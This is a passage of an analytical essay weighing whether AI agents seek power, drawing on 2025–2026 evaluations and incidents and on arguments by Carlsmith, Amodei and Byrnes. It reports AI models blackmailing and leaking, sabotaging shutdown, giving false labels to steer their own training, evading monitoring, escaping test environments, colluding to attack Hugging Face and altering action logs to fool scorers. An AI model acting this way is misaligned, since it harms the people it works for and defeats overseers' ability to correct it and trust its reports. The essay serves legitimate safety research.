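The leaks are weaker evidence about power-seeking. Anthropic guaranteed that the company would not shut the model down, and made clear that leaking would not increase the model's influence there. A model that leaked was therefore breaking a rule to pursue its goal, which is consistent with over-persistence as well as planning.

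Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, arranged in four opposing pairs. The model leaked at least occasionally with every goal. The rates were almost the same for serving American interests (57%) and sharing benefits globally (60%), as one would expect if opposed goals can favour the same means. But across all eight goals, the rates ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for protecting individual autonomy. The content of a goal evidently matters too, perhaps because an instruction to act ethically itself discourages leaking.

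Direct prohibitions helped only partly. In runs with both a conflict and a threat, instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaking from 96% to 75%.

The researchers removed the honest alternatives and refined the prompts on two Claude models to make misbehaviour more likely, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents would misbehave this way in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

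#### Was the model playing a part?

The blackmail scenario, in which an AI discovers an affair hours before its own shutdown, resembles the plot of a thriller. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic came to believe that the blackmail originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This supports the role-play explanation, but a model could also learn from such stories how to reason about its own survival, so the origin of the tendency does not settle whether the model now calculates the benefits of blackmail.

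Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4 was merely going along with a test. Across 500 runs, it asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation. This result counts against the idea that the model misbehaved because it thought nothing was at stake. It does not rule out the role-play explanation, since a model playing a character might also call the situation real.

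Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way, but low rates in later tests are hard to interpret. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says the model recognised these scenarios as tests so often that the company did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations.

A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling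 it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A model that thinks the blackmail scenario tests resourcefulness might therefore act differently from one that thinks it tests ethics.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when Palisade had told it in advance to allow the shutdown. Some people took this as a sign of a survival drive.

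Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* built a similar environment, changed the instructions step by step, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| A statement that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
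| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown after the quiz is finished | 100% |

A model counted as non-compliant even if it only looked at a file or tried to submit its answers early, so the 93% for Gemini in the first row is not a rate of sabotage. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini did not resist in any of 500 runs. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after the quiz.

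A strong survival drive should have appeared in the last two rows, but it did not. Over-persistence fits the whole table better. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the warning, it wrote in its reasoning about finishing the task or saving its progress. The results also fit planning that values power as a means to an end, because staying on does not help with a quiz that is already over.

Readers of the post disagreed about how reassuring it was. One commenter argued that the models had inferred that staying on was useful, as instrumental convergence predicts, but had given more weight to a clear instruction. In the commenter's view, that instruction would not stop them from taking other useful but unwanted actions. A member of the DeepMind team distinguished this "narrow" reasoning, which concerns one task and one obstacle, from a "general" tendency to self-preservation produced by training.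 The commenter replied that both involved the same kind of reasoning, because a model that reasoned further would infer that staying on helps with many more tasks.

The commenter is right that the logic is the same, but the wider version gives an agent a motive only if the agent has something further to achieve. The models that finished the quiz and then shut down evidently had no goal that lasted beyond it, or did not act on one. Agents with jobs lasting months would face the conflict much more often.

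Ambiguous instructions can't fully explain models' resistance to shutdown. In follow-up work, Palisade told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but did not end it, and that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own prompts. It concluded that models are very sensitive to wording. This sensitivity doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but it makes one hard to measure.

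Part of this sensitivity may come from experience with puzzles. In 89% of the runs where Gemini did not comply despite the warning, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also thinks the claim that systems would resist in ways that lead to an existential catastrophe is much stronger and needs its own support.

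#### What clearer instructions can do

The DeepMind prompt is cleaner in the designers' sense because it ranks two instructions that would otherwise conflict. It made a great difference without anyone retraining the models or locating a goal inside them. But a clear ranking covers only the conflicts its author thought of. If the company told its budget agent that shutdown takes precedence over the budget, that should determine what the agent does on Friday, though not whether it may use its wider access to freeze another department's purchases.

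Fortune (2026) describes another Google DeepMind study in which scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the researchers removed language stressing the goal's importance from the prompt. Businesses almost never use such language in their prompts, according to the study. The result is consistent with over-persistence as an explanation, since a model told to "achieve this at all costs" may take the instruction literally.

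Experiments on "peer preservation" fit that explanation less well. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown, although the prompts did not stress any goal. For example, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with, which would not obviously help with an assigned task. According to a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be reproducing patterns in human data, where people protect those they empathise with.

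### New failures in summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject with newer models and looked for other kinds of failure. They had an AI auditor run simulated workplaces, usually 20 times per model. In these simulations, models acted on moral objections more often than they acted to protect themselves.

One scenario involved a fictional research project to remove a model's capacity for introspection. The agent running the experiments had objected on welfare grounds, and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did, though many blocked or changed the work openly. Gemini also suspected a test most often, but it secretly sabotaged the project only slightly more often in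 the runs where it said it suspected one.

Other failures came from too much obedience. When a company founder asked for help hiding a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.5 helped hide the payment in some runs and went against the founder's wishes by warning investors in others. Such variation would raise a model's error-incoherence score, but either action could do harm.

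#### A label with consequences

In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues varied what AI judges could achieve by their answers. They showed the judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to label whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

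The researchers told the judge model that if it correctly labeled a refusal, developers would use the transcript to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the false label "compliant" in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4%. When the researchers instead said that the false label would discourage refusals, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

A simple habit of siding with refusals would have produced similar labels in both conditions. Over-persistence doesn't explain the false labels either, because the assigned task was to label accurately. The models seem to have chosen labels partly for their effects on training, which resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, though the values at stake were sometimes those of other models. They influenced an outcome without permission but did not gather resources or access for later use. Judges from other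 developers gave false labels much less often, between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time for four of them. The difference may be partly because the researchers had chosen cases involving values that matter to Claude.

Lynch and colleagues then defined "compliant" more strictly. Mythos Preview's false labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of attempts it gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to. Open refusals are much safer than false labels for the people relying on the labels. The clearer definition does not seem to have removed the model's preference about how developers should train future models.

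### A model trained to seek reward

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment testing the company's suspicion that models learn broader misbehaviour from training tasks on which they can cheat. Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat.

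The researchers then tested the model in simulations where another language model played the computer systems. The retrained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems, including those of outside organisations. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to avoid monitoring so that it could cheat. In the cybersecurity simulations, it misbehaved more than the same model had before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

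Training is the likely cause, based on a comparison with an earlier version of the model. Anthropic concluded that the model was strongly motivated to achieve high scores and would take harmful actions to get them. If so, the model sought power as a means to a narrow goal, because control over the computers that determine a score is useful for any task. But training had also repeatedly rewarded the model for exploiting weaknesses in its environment, which could have made this a habit. Researchers could test for a habit by giving the model tasks on which it can easily earn full marks honestly. Continued attacks would suggest a habit, because a model that cares only about its score would have no reason to attack anything.

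In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that did not mention one. This may have been largely habit, since the notes would achieve nothing without a reviewer, but the model may have suspected that a hidden grader would read them. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. It has also found that training aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating and reward-seeking.

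### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain hidden data. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

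The agents with impossible tasks wanted a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. They could already work out the data they were looking for, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not put such a check in place. The attack is close to what Taylor calls misguided power-seeking, in which an agent's harmful steps succeed even though its overall plan cannot.

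Agents that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they took part because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

Over-persistence explains the start of the incident well. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks they could not complete, and OpenAI describes one of the main models as "highly persistent". Over-persistence explains less well why the agents then divided up the work, built shared tools and gained administrator access to a system that many of them used. They were looking for methods that would work for any task on the benchmark, so they were acquiring power as a means to an end. This did not require a goal broader than a test score or one that extended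 beyond the next few days.

Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. A planner that optimized only its own score would gain nothing from this. The agents that recruited volunteers often approached agents with little to lose, but having little to lose does not explain why the volunteers agreed. A learned tendency to cooperate is a better explanation, and it may be related to the peer preservation that researchers found in other models.

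The agents got into Hugging Face's servers even though they were not especially coherent as a group. They duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict.

At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is deception for the sake of a test result, and the agents' reasoning in these cases showed no sign of the longer plan that scheming requires.

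These conclusions rest heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced their behaviour. The investigators also had to rely on AI tools that often made mistakes for much of the reading, and they could not run new experiments on the main model. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to investigate this question after serious incidents, preferably with independent researchers.

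### Incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems at three outside organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

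In its preliminary analysis, Anthropic inferred two failings. The models had first read that everything was a simulation, and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. They were also willing to do harm just to solve the exercise. This seems like over-persistence aided by motivated reasoning. However, a model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation would have had no reason to hold back, so this interpretation depends heavily on what the models believed, which Anthropic had not yet established.

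The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were less serious. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and worked around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic found minimal effects in the outside world. Working around a limit to get data fits over-persistence, since the access helps with the current task and there is no sign that Claude sought it for later use.

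IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty. A false tip brings the model no obvious power. The behavior looks more like a tendency to complete whatever form is on the page, in the voice of the person who would normally fill it in, than like power-seeking.

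### Changes that would separate the explanations

Each explanation makes different predictions about how an agent's behaviour should change when researchers alter one part of the situation.

| Change | Power as a means | Over-persistence | Habit or role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task is finished | The agent complies unless it has further goals | The agent complies | The agent may still resist |
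| A capable replacement will pursue the same goal | The agent accepts it | The agent may insist on finishing the task itself | The agent may still resist |
| Useful access is available before the agent needs it | The agent takes it | The agent ignores it | The agent takes it if training rewarded similar steps |
| The benefits stay the same but the dramatic story disappears | Little changes | Little changes | Resistance falls |
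| Detection becomes much more likely | The agent holds back | Little changes | Little changes |

The DeepMind team made the first change, and Anthropic's threat-only condition comes close to the second. The third would be especially useful because most of the agents in these tests and incidents already had a task that the forbidden step would help with. In a week when spending is far below the limit, a company could offer its budget agent access to the purchasing system, say it is for emergencies only, and see whether the agent takes it. To separate foresight from habit, the company could repeat the offer and tell the agent that the access will expire before the next bill arrives. An agent that plans ahead should decline this second offer, because the access can no longer help with the budget.

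## Whether stronger AI will become more single-minded, 2025–2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent, but they had no plan beyond passing a test. Researchers agree more about models like these than about their successors. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical person would want, but was still very worried about future models.

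The dispute is over whether the mixture of habits, roles and short-lived aims in today's models will last. If it disappears as models become more capable, the old picture of a maximising agent, which fits current systems badly, may fit future ones well.

### Alien drives and safe instructions

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known recent case for pessimism. According to Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the book's central argument is that current training methods give AIs a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high reward, and that these drives lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or in situations unlike training. This argument does not assume that AIs start with a single coherent goal.

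Suppose training leaves a model with a drive to have conversations in which people thank it. As long as the model can only write answers, being helpful is the easiest way to satisfy this drive. A model that could reshape its surroundings might get far more thanks from simulated users, or from people it keeps drugged and grateful. On this view, the messy origin of a model's drives does not make it safe, because greater ability lets it satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with helping anyone.

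Carlsmith agrees that alien motives would be a problem in an AI that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes. Even slightly flawed human-like motives might be. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, and the most important motives for this are those that lead an AI to reject opportunities to go rogue. These motives concern actions rather than distant outcomes, much like a person's refusal to steal. They don't have to be built from human concepts, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

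He compares this with image recognition. Image models classify pictures in partly inhuman ways, and they misclassify certain altered images that would not fool a person. They can still be reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike those in their training data.

The comparison leaves out the effect of search. Nobody takes ordinary photographs to fool a classifier, but an agent searching for the best way to reach a goal may find the very options that its scruples don't rule out. Suppose the agent's scruples lead it to reject 99.9% of rogue options. If it considers 1,000 of them and the failures are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The risk is much lower for an agent that stops looking as soon as it sees that a plan involves going rogue.

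Carlsmith concedes this weakness, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy". He also concedes that his reply gives no extra reassurance about AIs that fake good behaviour, and that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He is most optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make the next generation safe. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

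### Amodei on messy models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects both the view that AIs will only ever do what people ask and the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes the case for inevitability as "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people have mistaken for proof. He objects most to its hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner". He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motives and personas learned from human writing.

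Amodei still takes the danger seriously. In the version of the argument he finds plausible, models behave in many unexpected ways. Some of this behaviour will be "coherent, focused, and persistent", and some of it will also be destructive. He expects models to stay coherent for longer, because longer tasks require it. He thinks the combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" is enough for existential danger, without a specific story about how it would arise.

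Amodei suggests that a model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players. It might also develop a paranoid or violent personality. Amodei does not regard any of these as power-seeking, exactly, but power would be useful to a model acting on any of them. He doubts that other AIs would reliably restrain such a model, because companies use similar training methods, which could fail in all their systems at once.

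#### One goal or a hundred

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man and quotes Yudkowsky's reply: "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." Yudkowsky explains that writers used a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is easy to discuss. He says one that also wants staples, or a hundred different things, would produce the same results.

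A calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose an AI wants up to 1,000 tonnes of paperclips, 10,000 tonnes of staples and 10 million tonnes of clocks. Once it is powerful enough to satisfy all three goals, about 99.9% of its metal goes into clocks. The goal that takes longest to satisfy ends up dominating its behaviour. Critics of Amodei's essay therefore object that single-mindedness is the conclusion of an argument about what happens when an agent with many goals becomes very powerful, not a hidden assumption.

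The argument works for an agent that adds up the value of everything it wants and maximises the total. An AI with a hundred terms in its utility function still pursues them in a clean, consequentialist manner. Neither the argument nor the coherence theorems show that capable AIs will be agents of this kind, which was the other half of Amodei's complaint. The content of the goals also matters, as in Thorstad's example of the agent that builds data centres.

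A defender of Amodei could say that a programming agent learns to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists. It might understand that taking over a data centre would improve its chances of finishing, without being motivated to do so. Critics reply that such an agent would be weaker than one willing to use any method that works, so somebody will eventually build the more dangerous kind. This may be right, but it is a prediction about competition between developers, like Gwern's case for agents over tools, and doesn't show that the programming agent itself would change.

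Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations and will fall away as they do. He says the same thing happens to people who become sufficiently advanced in one area. He has a point, since a chess grandmaster has fewer bad habits at the board than a beginner. But much of a grandmaster's skill consists of recognising good moves without calculating every alternative. Skill can also remove errors from one activity without making a person ruthless in others or organising their whole mind around a single aim.

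Carlsmith also denies that power-seeking requires consequentialism. An agent that tried to be virtuous could decide that it would do more good with more power, and an agent that followed rules could gather power within them. Both seem possible, but an agent that gained influence only by permitted means would not be going rogue in his sense. So more kinds of agents might seek power, but they would not all necessarily take it from people.

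### Byrnes's argument from great feats

In an imaginary dialogue with an optimist, Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, gives an argument for the conclusion that Amodei's critics say they had reached. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A ruthless sociopath, in Byrnes's sense, lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its ends, and does not care whether anyone lives or dies. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are not like this. His argument has five premises:

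1. An AI that can run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, does not succeed by chance. Some process must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two processes can do this in practice. The AI can want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, or it can imitate what skilled people would do.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond the data that people have created.
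4. Superintelligence has to go far beyond that data, so it must draw on the full power of consequentialism.
5. Consequentialism makes an AI ruthless by default, and nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

Byrnes concludes that superintelligence will be a ruthless sociopath unless someone first makes a breakthrough in alignment. He expects it to come from a new kind of AI that learns by reinforcement and plans with a model of the world, as he thinks the brain does. But he intends the argument to hold even if language models reach superintelligence first, because he thinks developers would have to make them more like this new kind of AI.

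The first premise is safe. If a project requires 100 decisions, each with ten options of which only one works, an agent choosing at random would succeed on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The other premises need more scrutiny.

#### Other ways to learn

Commenters asked why there should be only two processes. Byrnes accepted that ordinary programming can also achieve impressive things but doubted it could lead to superintelligence. He thought that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This makes his view a reasonable guess, but it is weak support for a premise that has to exclude every alternative.

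One commenter proposed bootstrapping, in which a model thinks about a problem for a long time, writes up its best work and then trains on it. Byrnes replied that some of this work would contain mistakes, and that training on it would make the model more confident in those mistakes and lead it to build on them in the next round. He expected that enough rounds of this would produce nonsense.

Another commenter pointed out that people learn from surprising observations. Someone who finds a shop closed on a Tuesday remembers it without imitating anyone or searching for a way to reach a goal. A system could learn a lot about the world this way, but it would still have to decide what to investigate and which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks those decisions require consequentialism.

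#### The sealed box

Byrnes says that imitation cannot go far, and he has a demanding test in mind. In his thought experiment, millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People had the same kind of brain 30,000 years ago as they have now, and they went on to invent writing, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not make comparable progress in the box.

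A commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate their ability to invent things, so Byrnes was describing bad imitation. Byrnes answered that a model can learn to write like Joe today, and like Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, without learning the process that changed him. He said that from the diaries of 1,000 students, the model would learn the subject and the usual mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject nobody has invented yet.

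The commenter then suggested that people who could remember only the last hour might still make discoveries by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes replied with the example of linear algebra, which has dozens of interlocking concepts. If each person had only an hour to read the notes and add to them, nobody would become familiar enough with the concepts to develop them further. He thinks a language model that keeps new knowledge only in its working text has the same problem, so it would need to keep updating its parameters.

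But something must then determine which updates to make. Byrnes argues that errors will build up without a reliable standard of success, and that with one, the models will increasingly learn from that standard rather than from people. Suppose the original training on human text counts for 100 units of influence and each century in the box adds another 100. After 99 centuries, the original training accounts for 1% of the total.

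One commenter proposed continuing to train the models' character throughout. If this made up a fifth of the training in every century, its share would not shrink however long the box remained closed. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which can reinforce those values. These replies show that the original models' decency need not fade. It is still unclear whether a fifth of the training would be enough to restrain the effects of the rest, since a share of training is only a rough guide to influence on behaviour.

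#### New mathematics in 2026

Byrnes published his argument in February 2026, before AI made a series of major mathematical discoveries. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. That month, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November.

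These results rule out the crude version of the third premise, that a language model can only rearrange what people already know. They do not meet the sealed-box test, which requires new fields that build on other new fields for centuries without human help. People supplied the questions and most of the concepts used to state them. Still, the discoveries weaken the worry about accumulating mistakes, at least in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof and reject a faulty one before any model learns from it. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

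The discoveries' implications for Byrnes's argument depend on where the ability came from. If it came mostly from learning to predict human text, imitation can achieve more than he thought. If it came mostly from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, consequentialist training can produce systems that achieve great feats and are, so far, not maximally ruthless. He could answer that these systems have only begun to draw on such training, and he could cite the break-ins of 2026 as early signs of its effects.

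An AI's single-mindedness may also be limited to one domain. A system trained to find valid proofs might do anything within mathematics to find one and have no aims outside it. Byrnes himself says he is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. The fourth premise is about AIs that run companies and make new science on their own, where success depends on what happens in the world. Progress in mathematics shows that AI can go beyond human data in a field where success is easy to check, but doing so in business or politics is a different problem.

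#### From search to ruthlessness

To support the fifth premise, Byrnes cites the experience of people who built planning and reinforcement-learning systems before language models became dominant. Such systems score well in ways their programmers never intended. He calls these algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". They turn "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, perhaps by forcibly drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" into a reason not to get caught lying.

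This record is good evidence that search exploits gaps in an objective. It is weaker evidence about indifference to people, because a program that plays a boat-racing game has no concept of a person. One commenter noted that a planner ranks possible futures by its own learned concepts, which could include obedience or keeping promises, but that a strong search might then find plans that look obedient by the AI's own standard without being so. Planners already need protection against such errors to work well in the real world, so the techniques that make them competent might also help make their social goals reliable.

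Humans are the obvious counterexample, because they are consequentialist enough to have built a civilisation, yet most are not sociopaths. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks a similar solution probably exists for AI, but that nobody has found it and that it might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community.

Several commenters thought ordinary selection might be enough to produce trustworthy AI. They argued that evolution favoured trustworthy people, and that developers can watch an AI far more closely than people can watch one another. Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy any honest strategy that works and cheat only when that works better, so training should be neutral at best and will more likely favour ruthless agents over honest ones.

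Suppose honest work earns 10 points per task, undetected cheating earns 12 and getting caught loses 20. Cheating earns more on average only if the chance of escaping detection is above about 94%. An agent that always knows its chances will never do worse on average than an honest one. But an agent that thinks its chance is 97% when it is really 85% earns an average of 7.2 points from cheating, so training would favour honesty. Byrnes's reply therefore assumes an agent that judges its overseers well. That is plausible for a superintelligence but less so for the AIs that come before it, and developers will have the best chance to shape the character of those earlier AIs.

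Byrnes is not reassured by the possibility of reading an AI's internal states. If developers found scheming and started again with the same method, he would expect the same result. If they instead trained the AI until the signs of scheming disappeared, it might learn to hide its thoughts. Developers could also change the method, but they would need to know which change to make.

The argument is strongest as a warning about building AI through very long, open-ended learning from a standard of success that leaves people out. It does not establish that every route to superintelligence has this form. Most of the uncertainty is in the second and fifth premises, which both depend partly on techniques that nobody has invented yet.

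### Would better philosophy make better schemers?

In November 2026 a related dispute arose over conceptual reasoning, the philosophy-like thinking that people need for problems they cannot settle by experiment or proof. Whether capable agents tend to seek power is partly such a problem. The post *A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* had argued that developers should make AIs better at this kind of reasoning. It acknowledged that doing so could also help AIs scheme, and called this a more important drawback than any effect on how soon powerful AI arrives. But it predicted that better conceptual reasoning would "accelerate AI safety more than it accelerates scheming".

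williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, expects the opposite. On this view, current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and what stops them from scheming is largely that they reason badly about such questions. To scheme, a model has to work out what it wants, how training might change this, and whether waiting would be worthwhile, and it can seldom test its answers. A model can be excellent at programming and poor at all of this. williawa argues that the weakness has little to do with the abilities an AI would need to succeed at a takeover. Fixing it would therefore bring coherently misaligned agents sooner, and leave people less time to use AIs that are skilled at narrower tasks but not yet able to scheme.

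Some recent behaviour fits this account. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes "sparks of scheming", meaning pieces of the reasoning needed for scheming that models have not yet joined into a coherent whole. GLM-5.3 reasoned that dishonest shortcuts "could poison training data" and chose to behave well for that reason. In one training task, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the grader would reward it, and worked out that training would penalise an honest answer relative to the wrong one. In such cases, it sometimes deliberately gives the answer it expects to be rewarded, with an elaborate justification.

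The motives in these examples are mostly well-meaning. GLM-5.3 even described resisting shutdown as a pattern that training must not reinforce. Better reasoning might make such a model more reliably good, or better at steering its own training towards values its developers never approved. Either would make the model more coherent, but the effect on safety depends on whether its values include leaving decisions about its training to people.

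Leaving agents weak at conceptual reasoning is also risky, because Taylor's misguided agents can break into a computer but cannot tell that the plan behind the break-in is hopeless. With better conceptual reasoning, such an agent might give up the plan or wait for a better one. People would then see fewer clumsy attempts and get fewer warnings.

### What would change their minds

When a commenter asked what would change his mind, Byrnes gave three examples, in decreasing order of how much they would surprise him:

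- A company skips training on human text altogether, uses only reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and gets an AI that is not a psychopath. He would definitely feel confused.
- A company uses so much reinforcement learning that the AI's written reasoning is no longer recognisable in any language, and the AI is still not a psychopath. He would probably feel confused.
- Researchers stop finding that reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities a model already had, and instead see results that the original model would have had perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing, even with the cleverest sampling. He might feel confused.

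He added that feeling confused falls short of changing his mind. The first observation may never be available, since companies have little reason to throw away what models learn from human text. The mathematics of 2026 could help test the third. Researchers could take the model that produced a new proof, go back to the version that existed before reinforcement learning, and estimate how likely that version was to find the same proof.

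Carlsmith and Amodei answered different questions, but both of their arguments depend on things that people can observe. Carlsmith is reassured by how well current models generalise to new situations despite having strange drives. He would be much less reassured if more capable models rejected rogue options less reliably in unfamiliar situations. Amodei relies on the variety of motives that researchers find in models. Finding that one motive had come to control the others would count against his argument. Longer and steadier work would not, because he already expects coherence to increase.

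More evidence that models have many motives should not change Yudkowsky's mind, because he thinks the number of motives is irrelevant. It would be more relevant to observe a system that was far better than people at long, open-ended work and kept turning down useful power, even when it had good reason to believe nobody would find out if it took it. Even this would be inconclusive, because a system that was scheming patiently might also turn down power until it was more confident of success.

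The dispute about conceptual reasoning may be the easiest to test. Researchers could train two versions of a model that are equally good at programming and improve conceptual reasoning in only one. They could then measure how much each version contributes to safety research and how often it schemes when given the chance. If the improved version schemed more but contributed little extra, this would support williawa. If it contributed much more and schemed no more often, this would support the other side, unless it had simply become better at recognising the test.
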